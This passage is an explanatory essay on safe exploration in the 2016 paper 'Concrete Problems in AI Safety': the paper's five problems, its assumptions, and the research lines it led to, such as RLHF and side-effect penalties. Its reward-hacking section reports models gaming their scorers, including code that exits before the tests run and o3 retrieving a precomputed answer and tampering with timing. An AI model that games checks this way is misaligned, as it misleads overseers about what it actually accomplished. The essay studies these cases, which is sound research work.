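# Safe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and how well its assumptions fit language-model agents

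## What did the 2016 paper propose, and what were its five problems?

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn by trial and error without doing serious harm. Machine-learning researchers had been working on it for years when Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, included it among five problems that they thought could lead to accidents. Their paper, which appeared on 21 June 2016, is part survey and part research agenda. For each problem, they review earlier work, propose approaches and suggest experiments that researchers could start on.

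Six people wrote the paper: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Paul Christiano of Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory about six months old. Amodei moved to OpenAI in July 2016. He later cofounded Anthropic, a company that builds language models, and became its chief executive.

### What counts as an accident

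Amodei and colleagues define an "accident" narrowly, as a case where a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". Nobody intends the harm, so the definition excludes deliberate misuse, attacks by outsiders, privacy and fairness, which the paper's closing pages list as related topics.

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object that under such a definition the fault lies in the technical design and is judged only against what the designer wanted. One of their cases is a 2018 test drive in which an Uber car hit and killed a woman. The software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, but such failures were to be expected from an unfinished product, and Uber was testing it on public roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board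 blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture", in which managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. The objection is sound on this point, since a classification of technical faults leaves out poor oversight by managers. It is less clear whether the crash was a failure of exploration in the 2016 sense. Raji and Dobbe count any harm that arises from the learning process, including harm done while a company gathers data. Amodei and colleagues mean, more specifically, harm from an agent taking an uncertain action in order to learn from it, and Raji and Dobbe do not describe the Uber car as doing this.

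### Why the paper left superintelligence aside

In 2016, much of the public argument about AI risk concerned superintelligence, meaning hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Amodei and colleagues thought one could discuss accidents without such scenarios, and that starting from them made the discussion less precise. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

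Amodei gave fuller reasons in two interviews. In the first, published by Conn (2016) as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that he saw a gap between two bodies of writing. Machine-learning papers on safety took little notice of one another and often concerned a single application. Writers from outside the field, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had warned about machines smarter than humans. Amodei found them thought-provoking but wanted researchers to keep, for the time being, to the kinds of system that already existed. A year later, in Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, he added that nobody can do research on artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks) while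 nobody can build one. He proposed finding a problem with the same structure in a present-day system and experimenting on that. On this view, an image classifier that fails on faces unlike those in its training data has the same fault as a general intelligence that learned in a simulation and then breaks things in the real world.

He told Wiblin that the work could turn out to be mostly ordinary machine learning, with the final systems too different for it to matter. Agents built on language models now raise more or less the same question about whether the work applies.

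The compromise pleased people who disagreed about much else. Amodei told Baum that Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised the paper in the press. Karnofsky (2016) recommended it on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder interested in risks from advanced AI, in a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation, so the recommendation did not come from an outsider. For their systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used the 2016 paper as one of 11 highly influential papers from which to trace further literature. After reading 383 papers, they doubted that near-term and long-term safety divide as neatly as people often assume, which is close to what Amodei had hoped to show.

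### Reinforcement learning in outline

Most of the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and a number called the reward measures how well it is doing. The policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that chooses an action for each observation. Training repeats a loop in which the agent observes, the policy picks an action, the surroundings change, the agent receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The objective, which the designer sets by choosing the reward, is to maximise the expected total reward over time rather than the next reward alone. Textbooks often write this total as E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number below one, makes distant rewards count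 for less.

Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them, even when they look worse than the familiar choice. Without it, a policy that always takes the best action known so far can keep repeating a mediocre one. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gives the example of a cleaning robot that carries each piece of rubbish to a bin outside the room. This works, but only a robot that spends some time exploring will discover a smaller bin inside the room, fill that first and make a single trip.

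Amodei and colleagues mention two common exploration methods. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the best action it knows but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. With ε at 0.05, a robot that makes 1,000 decisions makes about fifty of them at random. Under R-max, the agent treats an unfamiliar action as though it gave the highest possible reward until it has tried the action often enough to learn its actual reward. Neither method distinguishes harmless unfamiliar actions from dangerous ones.

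### Three sources of accidents, five problems

The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process things go wrong and illustrates them with a robot that cleans an office.

Two of the five problems arise when the objective itself is wrong, so an agent that pursues exactly what the reward measures causes harm. A side effect is a harmful change to the surroundings that the objective does not cover. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase in its path because the vase does not affect its reward. Reward hacking is earning reward in a way that defeats the designer's intent. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

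In other cases the designer knows the right objective but can't practically evaluate it often. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and guess the rest. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising behaviour that takes too much time or effort for people to check often. Amodei's example for Baum was a robot that must decide what to throw away. It could always be right by asking everyone in the building about every object, but nobody would buy such a robot. If it guesses instead, it may throw out a ticket for tomorrow's concert.

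In the remaining two problems, the agent has a correct objective but behaves badly because of what it has not learned. One is safe exploration. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting. The other is distribution shift, where the situations a system meets in use differ from those it met in training. A robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors may keep using them in an office, or it may wash the office pet with soap.

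The paper's abstract describes both as undesirable behaviour "during the learning process", which fits the mop better than the factory robot, which may have finished learning. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, describes the system as extrapolating from limited training data or relying on an inadequate model, which fits both.

### What sets safe exploration apart

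Suppose the robot trains in the same office indefinitely. The extra training doesn't teach it to protect the vase, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. If anything, reward hacking becomes more likely, since the robot has more chances to find a loophole. Visible dirt also remains a poor measure of whether the user is satisfied. Training does help with the wet mop, because once the robot has short-circuited an outlet and received a large penalty, it will tend to leave outlets alone.

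In that last case the objective was correct and included the penalty, but the penalty arrives after the damage. An agent that starts with no knowledge of outlets learns that the action is bad by taking it, or by taking something like it, so a correct reward function gives no protection on the first attempt. In the interview with Baum, Amodei compared this to a child who has never touched a stove, who may be learning in the right way and still burn someone. Some mistakes also prevent further learning. A robot helicopter that experiments with its propellers and crashes may be beyond repair.

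In OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman ask whether an agent can learn to navigate "without ever falling off a ledge". Avoiding every fall is hard because standard RL maximises an average, and a method can have an excellent average while failing badly a few times early on.

Distribution shift is the problem closest to safe exploration, because the objective is correct in both. An exploring agent can cause harm by trying something unfamiliar in order to learn about it, whereas a system under distribution shift can cause harm by applying what it has already learned, often with high confidence, without detecting that the situation is new. The two problems overlap in practice. Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent that is unsure in unfamiliar surroundings could explore through a low-stakes experiment, such as trying a risky chemical reaction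 under controlled conditions first.

Safe exploration arguably had the largest existing literature of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues mostly summarised that work, grouping it into six approaches, including expert demonstrations and human checks on risky actions.

### Three trends, and the agents that came later

Olah's announcement called the five problems "minor issues today", but Amodei and colleagues expected three trends to make them more serious. The first was the growing promise of RL, in which each action an agent takes alters what it sees and can do next. Amodei mentioned to Baum a recent Google announcement about using RL to control power in its data centres. The second was the growing complexity of agents and their environments. A richer environment contains more things that an objective can leave out, and a more capable agent can find more elaborate ways to hack a reward.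 The third was growing autonomy. A person can usually correct a speech recogniser's errors by reading the transcript, but a system that runs an industrial process may do damage before anyone can step in. Designers had so far handled many safety problems with ad hoc fixes and case-by-case rules, and Amodei and colleagues argued that fully autonomous systems would need a more unified approach.

Language models appear in the paper only as programs that might confidently produce offensive text, not as programs that take actions.

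A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) formally describes it as a random function that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over possible replies. A language-model agent is a language model with tools attached. The model writes an instruction, other software carries it out in a browser, a command line or some other program, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes among its examples Anthropic's Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, which let a model open applications, click buttons and fill in forms. In RL terms, the model is the policy, what it reads is the observation, and each instruction to a tool is an action.

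## What did the paper ask for under safe exploration, and what did it assume?

Amodei and colleagues discuss safe exploration in section 6 of their paper, which is about two pages long. They explain why exploration is dangerous, sort earlier research into six approaches to making it safer, and propose one experiment. Their examples are robot helicopters, power grids and search-and-rescue operations, and they did not have language-model agents in mind.

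### Why exploration is dangerous

In an Atari game, a bad exploratory move loses some points or hurts the player's character, and the next game starts over, but a real machine may wreck itself or get into a state it can't leave.

Epsilon-greedy exploration and R-max don't account for the danger of exploratory actions. R-max is arguably worse, since it would lead a robot to touch an electrical outlet because it had never touched one before.

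Amodei and colleagues suspected that newer exploration methods could do more harm than older ones. In these newer methods, an agent follows one exploratory plan over many steps instead of making isolated random choices. They cite bootstrapped DQN, a 2016 method in which a neural network holds several different estimates of how good each action is. The agent picks one estimate at the start of a game and acts on it until the end. This helps when the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of moves, but a hazard may lie there too. Suppose a hazard is ten steps away in a straight line and the agent can move in four directions. An agent moving at random goes directly there about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576), whereas an agent with a mistaken plan to go there arrives on the first. The paper warns that a coherent bad policy may be "more insidious than mere random actions", but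 offers no experiment to test this.

Even so, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that an agent could often predict which actions are dangerous without knowing much about its environment. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer. Epsilon-greedy exploration can't use such knowledge because it picks exploratory actions at random.

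Engineers often write safety rules by hand. A helicopter's designers, for example, can program it to override its learned policy and spin its propellers to gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground. According to Amodei and colleagues, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them ahead of time. They expected that condition to fail as agents became more autonomous and took on more complex work, since nobody could write a rule for every way of damaging a power grid. They therefore asked for a "more principled approach" that would also cover dangers no designer had written a rule for.

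### How quickly the risk adds up

Take an agent beside a ledge that can move in four directions, one of them over the edge. It has already learned the best move, which is safe, and makes it 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time it picks one of the four moves at random. Its chance of falling at each step is

0.10 × ¼ = 0.025, or 2.5%.

If it stays beside the ledge for 100 steps, it has about a 92% chance of falling (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). By step 28, it is more likely than not to have fallen.

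This agent's best guess is right at every step, so all its falls come from exploration. Cutting the random moves to 1% lowers the risk of a fall over 100 steps to about 22%, but over 1,000 steps the risk is back at 92%, and the agent tries new things only a tenth as often. Most agents would spend less time near the edge, but one that walks beside it for ten steps on each trip, with 10% of its moves random, still falls on more than one trip in five.

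Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on RL has a similar exercise, cliff walking, which IntroRL's *Chapter 6 TD Learning* works through in code. The agent loses one point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of the best course while ignoring the agent's own random moves, learns a path right along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa takes those random moves into account and learns a longer path further from the edge. Both algorithms learn about the cliff from the agent's falls, which is possible only because the agent can start again after each one.

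*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a similar theoretical result about asymptotically optimal agents, which are guaranteed to eventually behave as well as possible in any of a wide class of environments. To meet that guarantee, an agent has to keep trying new things, because something untried might turn out better. The paper proves that in sufficiently difficult environments, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The result concerns idealised agents and doesn't rule out safe learning by an agent with a more modest goal, but it suggests that exploring safely means giving up the guarantee of finding the best policy in every environment. The same researchers later tested an agent with a weaker guarantee whose exploration is overseen by another agent.

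### Six routes to safer exploration

Five of the six routes in section 6 rely on something the agent did not learn by its own trial and error, such as a pilot's flights or a person's judgement. The sixth, risk-sensitive criteria, changes what the agent maximises. Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor that always earns 10 points, or a staircase that earns 12 points on 99% of trips and loses 100 on the other 1%, when the robot falls. The staircase averages 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88 points, so a robot that maximises the average takes the stairs. A robot that maximises the average of its worst 5% of trips takes the corridor, which scores 10 by that measure, while the stairs score −10.4. Other criteria penalise variance or consider only the worst case. Researchers had not yet tested these methods with deep neural networks. The robot also needs some way to learn about the risk of falling,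 preferably before it falls. Amodei and colleagues pointed to new work on measuring the uncertainty in a network's estimates, which risk-sensitive methods could use.

Demonstrations can reduce the need to explore. For example, an expert pilot can fly a helicopter while the algorithm records the flights. The algorithm then either imitates them or uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the pilot was trying to achieve. If the flights are close to the best possible, the agent may not need to explore. Otherwise, it can start from the pilot's policy and try only small changes to it.

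With simulated exploration, the helicopter can crash many times in software before it flies outdoors under a more cautious policy. But Amodei and colleagues wrote that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because a simulator can't capture many complex situations perfectly. They also saw a research problem in how systems that alternate between learning and use can safely update their policies from somewhat inaccurate simulated results and real results that an older policy produced.

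Bounded exploration lets the agent explore freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm or leaves time for a rescue. A quadcopter high above the ground is in such a region. One way to draw the boundary is to require that the agent can always get back to where it was. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel tried this in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), using a modified R-max algorithm on a simulated two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. They varied the required level of safety, δ, and measured how much a rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell over 15,000 time steps. It fell by 7,680 with δ at 0.98, by 12,660 at 0.90, and by 35,975 at 0.70, so the rover learned more slowly under stricter safety requirements. In randomly generated grid worlds, however, the agent explored a larger share of the squares with safety limits, because without them it could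 get into places from which it couldn't return.

Amodei himself later criticised this definition of safety in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, written with Ray and Achiam. They objected that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A kitchen robot under such a rule could never cook an egg, for example. Reversibility seems to suit a rover on unknown ground better than an agent whose job is to change things.

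Trusted policy oversight needs a fallback policy that the designers already trust and a model that predicts the results of actions. The agent may do anything the fallback could recover from. If the fallback needs 20 metres to pull a helicopter out of a dive, the agent may start that dive at 50 metres but not at 15.

The remaining approach is for the agent to ask a person before taking a risky action. Amodei and colleagues saw that this runs into the problem of scalable oversight, since an agent may explore too often or too fast for a person to keep up. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and explores on 5% of them would ask its supervisor 1,800 questions an hour. The agent would also have to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it would need something safe to do while it waits, which is harder for a helicopter that has to keep flying than for a cleaning robot that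 can stand still.

### The proposed test suite

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a set of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm. The catastrophes should follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent could predict and avoid them. An unmarked trapdoor in a random place would be unsuitable, because no agent could predict it. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already came close to meeting this requirement, but an agent might learn only the dangers specific to one such setting.

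"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore called for conceptually distinct pitfalls, "covering both physical and abstract catastrophes", and eventually a single architecture that could avoid the catastrophes in every environment. The template was bAbI, a collection of simple question-answering tasks that researchers used to compare language systems. The paper didn't define an abstract catastrophe. A crash is physical, and deleting a company's records would presumably count as abstract.

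Later suites of this kind include *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) and Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in a paper. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), uses an example similar to the tiger one, in which a self-driving car learns to avoid accidents without having any.

### Five assumptions

The examples and proposals in Section 6 depend on at least five assumptions, though the section contains no list of them. Later researchers adopted stronger forms of some of these assumptions.

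1. The learner starts nearly ignorant. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei described a robot that had never seen an electrical outlet and a helicopter that did not yet understand flight. The paper is less strict, since the tiger example depends on a little prior knowledge and demonstrations provide more. Later work often did without either. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), agents in this field often start with no prior knowledge and must explore to learn safe behaviour. A small hint can make a large difference, as an experiment in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) suggests. The agent had to cross an island, one of the gridworlds from 2017, without entering the water. When the researchers gave it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to rate squares at the water's edge low and squares further inland high,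 and it found the best route. Without the hint, the penalties put it off exploring and it settled on a worse one.

2. Exploration happens mainly in training. Amodei told Baum that the worry was harm done by a system "while it's not fully trained". The paper allows for some overlap in its remark about systems that alternate between learning and use. Leike and colleagues drew the line more sharply and defined safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. Self-driving cars already fitted this poorly. As Raji and Dobbe point out, their makers advertised the use of data from cars on the road to fine-tune their algorithms, so training continued after the cars had gone into use.

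3. A simulator keeps mistakes away from the world. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a simulator could teach an agent everything, but they took it for granted that a simulated crash damages nothing outside. (They mention sandboxes only under reward hacking, as a way to isolate an agent from its reward signal.) Ray and colleagues likewise described safety concerns in simulation as minimal. They predicted a shift towards training in the real world, although the environments they built for studying it were themselves simulated. Some later researchers did go further. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on real robots as well as in simulation, and they still call safe exploration a "fundamental challenge".

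4. A catastrophe can be recognised and scored. In the proposed suite, an agent that falls into a trap receives an extremely negative reward, so some program has to detect the fall. This may seem to contradict the argument that designers can't list every failure in advance. The two are compatible if recognising a disaster is easier than foreseeing it: an operator can tell that a power grid has failed without having thought of every way to make it fail. Ray and colleagues asked more of the designer, who in their scheme typically writes separate cost functions that count harm during training. They acknowledged that a badly designed cost function could leave an agent unsafe, and suggested learning cost functions from human data instead. One of the harms on their own list, a misleading answer to a question about a medical emergency, is much harder for a program to detect than a collision.

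5. The objective is correct. Amodei and colleagues built this into their classification of the problem, and Leike and colleagues kept it. In the island gridworld, the only one of their environments meant for safe exploration, the reward that the agent receives matches a hidden measure of what the designer wants. Ray and colleagues did not trust a single reward to do both jobs. If the penalty for harm is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, but a designer can't work out the right size before training. They kept task reward and safety costs apart for this reason, and had to assume instead that the two together cover everything that matters. In the ledge example, the objective is correct if it penalises a fall. If the designer had left the fall out, Amodei and colleagues would have classed the accident as a side effect.

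## Which research lines did the paper start, and which did it only name?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) only in a closing list of topics outside its five problems. It called the topic transparency and cited four existing papers on it. Interpretability therefore fits badly with some later accounts, which trace a large part of AI safety research to the paper. For example, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes work on alignment, controlling harmful behaviour and interpretability as having emerged from the paper's agenda.

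### A test of descent

In this section, a line of research counts as descending from the 2016 paper if later work on the same problem cites the paper as its motivation, shares an author with it, or carries out an experiment it proposed. A passing citation doesn't count. Researchers cite well-known papers out of habit, so a citation total is weak evidence of influence. The later work must address the same problem because otherwise the whole field of interpretability would count, since Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, has long worked in it.

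Passing the test shows that a research line is connected to the paper, but the later work might have happened without the paper, and some of the lines that pass build on research that predates it.

### Safe exploration already had a literature

In 1999 Eitan Altman published a book on constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an RL problem: a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Altman's version adds a cost c to each step and a limit d on the total, so the agent has to

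maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Constrained RL still uses this formulation. In 2005, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published work on replacing exploration with expert demonstrations. In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel published work on a Mars rover that had to be able to return to where it had been. By then the field was large enough to need surveys, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" refers readers to two of them, by Pecka and Svoboda (2014) and García and Fernández (2015).

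In safe exploration, the paper led directly to test environments. AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym each provide part of the suite proposed in section 6, and Amodei co-authored the second. But Safety Gym's separate reward and cost come from the older constrained formulation. Without the 2016 paper, researchers would probably still have studied safe exploration with much the same mathematics, though perhaps with fewer shared benchmarks.

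According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied dangerous actions by language-model agents mainly when evaluating finished agents. ToolEmu, a test from 2024, uses a second language model to imitate the agent's tools, so that risky actions can be spotted without taking effect. Other systems check an agent's actions while it runs, and one of them, POLAR, blocks actions that are hard to reverse. This resembles the rover's rule, but the resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other. Blocking a finished agent's actions also doesn't make its learning any safer.

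### Scalable oversight: from Atari to chat models

The evidence that the paper started a research line is strongest for scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or attempts but is judged on all of them, so it has to learn what predicts the reward. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts. Atari games would come next. An agent playing Space Invaders might ask for its reward on a few well-chosen frames, such as when an enemy ship blows up, and infer the rest. If agents could learn from so few rewards, a person could supply them for harder tasks such as robot locomotion.

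A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, went straight to human judges. Amodei was one of the six authors. Their agent never sees the score. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices. If the rewards that it predicts for the steps of one clip add up to A, and those for the other add up to B, it gives the first clip a probability of

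P = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

of being the person's choice. With A at 3 and B at 2, that is about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training adjusts the reward model to bring its predictions closer to that answer. Meanwhile an ordinary RL algorithm trains the agent to earn as much predicted reward as it can, and this produces new clips to judge. To make good use of the person's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked mostly about the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most. This was a crude form of the active questioning that the 2016 paper had described, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

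The agents needed little human feedback. People made 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, usually taking three to five seconds for each comparison, so an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robot tasks, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari results varied more. Agents trained on human feedback did better than those trained on the true reward in Enduro, a driving game, but the Q*bert agent never got past the first level. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to train a simulated robot to do backflips, for which it is hard to write a reward function by hand. They estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

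This work meets every part of the test, but it matches the proposed experiment only loosely, because people gave comparisons instead of the occasional true rewards in the 2016 proposal. It also drew on earlier research. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They made that approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex tasks.

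The method does nothing for safe exploration by itself, since a person sees a clip only after the agent has acted.

The people involved then applied the method to language models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, a retrospective on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Christiano (2023) recalls that he considered using artificial feedback in 2017 until Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. The first full result came in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), who again included Amodei and Christiano. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and used the choices to train GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. After 5,000 choices, people preferred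 the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues also added a term to the reward:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, π is the probability the model in training gives that reply, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reply that training has made eight times as likely loses about 2.1β. Without the penalty, the model can drift into incoherent text that the reward model happens to score highly. The 2016 paper had a similar idea of keeping a helicopter close to an expert pilot's policy, but its purpose was to prevent crashes, whereas the limit here is meant to keep the reward model reliable.

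By 2022 the method was in commercial use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Schulman and Christiano, who both co-wrote the 2016 paper, took part. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good replies, and trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's replies to prompts from a set of 33,000, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Lastly, it trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model to score the replies. People preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues trace the method to work on simulated robots and Atari games. *Reward learning from human preferences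 and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) had also used demonstrations first and preferences second.

How much chat models owe to this line of research is open to dispute. A commenter on Christiano's retrospective credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano replied that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that releasing a conversational product anyone could easily try mattered more. He also thought somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. The paper deserves only part of the credit for his work, because he had first written about the idea in 2015 and the paper's discussion of semi-supervised RL drew heavily on one of his essays. The 2016 paper and the 2017 experiment look like products of a programme he had already begun.

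Some later methods drop the trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) fits a language model directly to people's choices, without a separate reward model. It does not sample replies from the model during training, so the model does not explore at that stage.

The term "scalable oversight" has changed meaning since 2016, when the difficulty was that good evaluation took too long to do often. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The methods they review include debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, and training on feedback from another AI system. They find that most existing approaches lack formal guarantees and focus on single replies, so they cover long sequences of actions less well.

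### Side effects: two penalties that stayed in small worlds

Amodei and colleagues suggested reducing side effects by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings. They noted that an agent penalised whenever a room differs from its starting state will also try to stop other people from changing it. They therefore proposed comparing the room with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and testing the idea in a toy environment full of vases.

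In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues developed this into a precise measure. They cite the 2016 paper in their opening sentence, and three of the five had commented on a draft of it. Relative reachability measures how many states an action puts out of reach. A room with two vases, each intact or broken, has four possible states. If the agent waits, all four remain reachable. If it breaks one vase, it loses the two states in which that vase is intact, for a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states, for a penalty of 0.75. The older rule from safe exploration, based only on whether the agent can get back, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the other. The full measure also accounts for how long each state takes to reach.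 The agent then maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty, so it can still break eggs for an omelette if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it compares its actions with. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that compares the present with the starting state takes the dish away, because the customer can't uneat the sushi. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted, where the vase breaks, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both results by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step and following the consequences forward.

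Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in what an agent could achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could then pursue each auxiliary goal, compares this with doing nothing, and adds up the sizes of the differences. If it could score 10, 8 and 6 on three such goals by waiting, and 4, 8 and 9 by acting, the penalty is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. Overman and Bayati's version divides this by the total for waiting (24) to get 0.375, then multiplies by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent is. Gains count as well as losses, so the agent is also penalized for acquiring abilities that its task does not need. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people care about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports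 that randomly generated ones were enough to make agents avoid side effects in small environments. AUP derives from the 2016 paper indirectly, through an early version of relative reachability.

Neither measure seems to have become part of ordinary language-model training. Relative reachability averages over every state of the world, which is practical for a grid of squares but not for the contents of a company's computers. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers such measures applicable only to relatively simple environments, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its surroundings. Developers could also use human judgment instead. Christiano contrasts human evaluation of an action's expected consequences with attempts to define "low impact" formally. A person who ranks replies can mark one down for a harmful change without a definition, but only if they notice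 the harm.

However, AUP has been applied to language models that are already trained. Overman and Bayati replace its auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Their method penalizes each action according to how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each step, the system raises λ if harm occurred and lowers it slightly if not, until the rate of harm settles near a target the user chose. In their tests, weaker overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that the researchers had made misaligned. Because a target rate above zero allows some harm, the method is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes.

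### Reward hacking: from game glitches to scoring programs

Reward hacking was known before Amodei and colleagues wrote about it. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that kept time but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby PC. RL agents had also already won video games by exploiting glitches. The paper grouped such cases under one heading and listed possible defences, including training a reward model in advance and then freezing it so that the agent could not influence it.

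Christiano and colleagues tested something very close to this in 2017. When they gathered human comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. They cite the 2016 paper when describing this result. Their remedy was to collect comparisons throughout training, so that people could correct the reward model as the agent found new behaviour.

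Once agents worked in language, they could exploit the habits of the people judging them. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles using 60,000 comparisons, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. People preferred these summaries to ones written by humans. The researchers suspected that some of the judges checked accuracy by looking for copied text, which is quick but rewards copying. A much simpler program that copied the first three sentences of each article did at least as well.

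Frontier models now game the programs that score them. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to write code that quit before the tests could run, which the scoring system counted as success. That June, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described a case in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a piece of code faster. The model wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

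The early part of this line clearly descends from the paper. The later part is harder to credit to it, because any company that trains models against automatic tests would have run into the problem and had a commercial reason to study it. The paper gave the problem a widely used description and made it seem worth studying before the problem was common.

### Distribution shift went its own way

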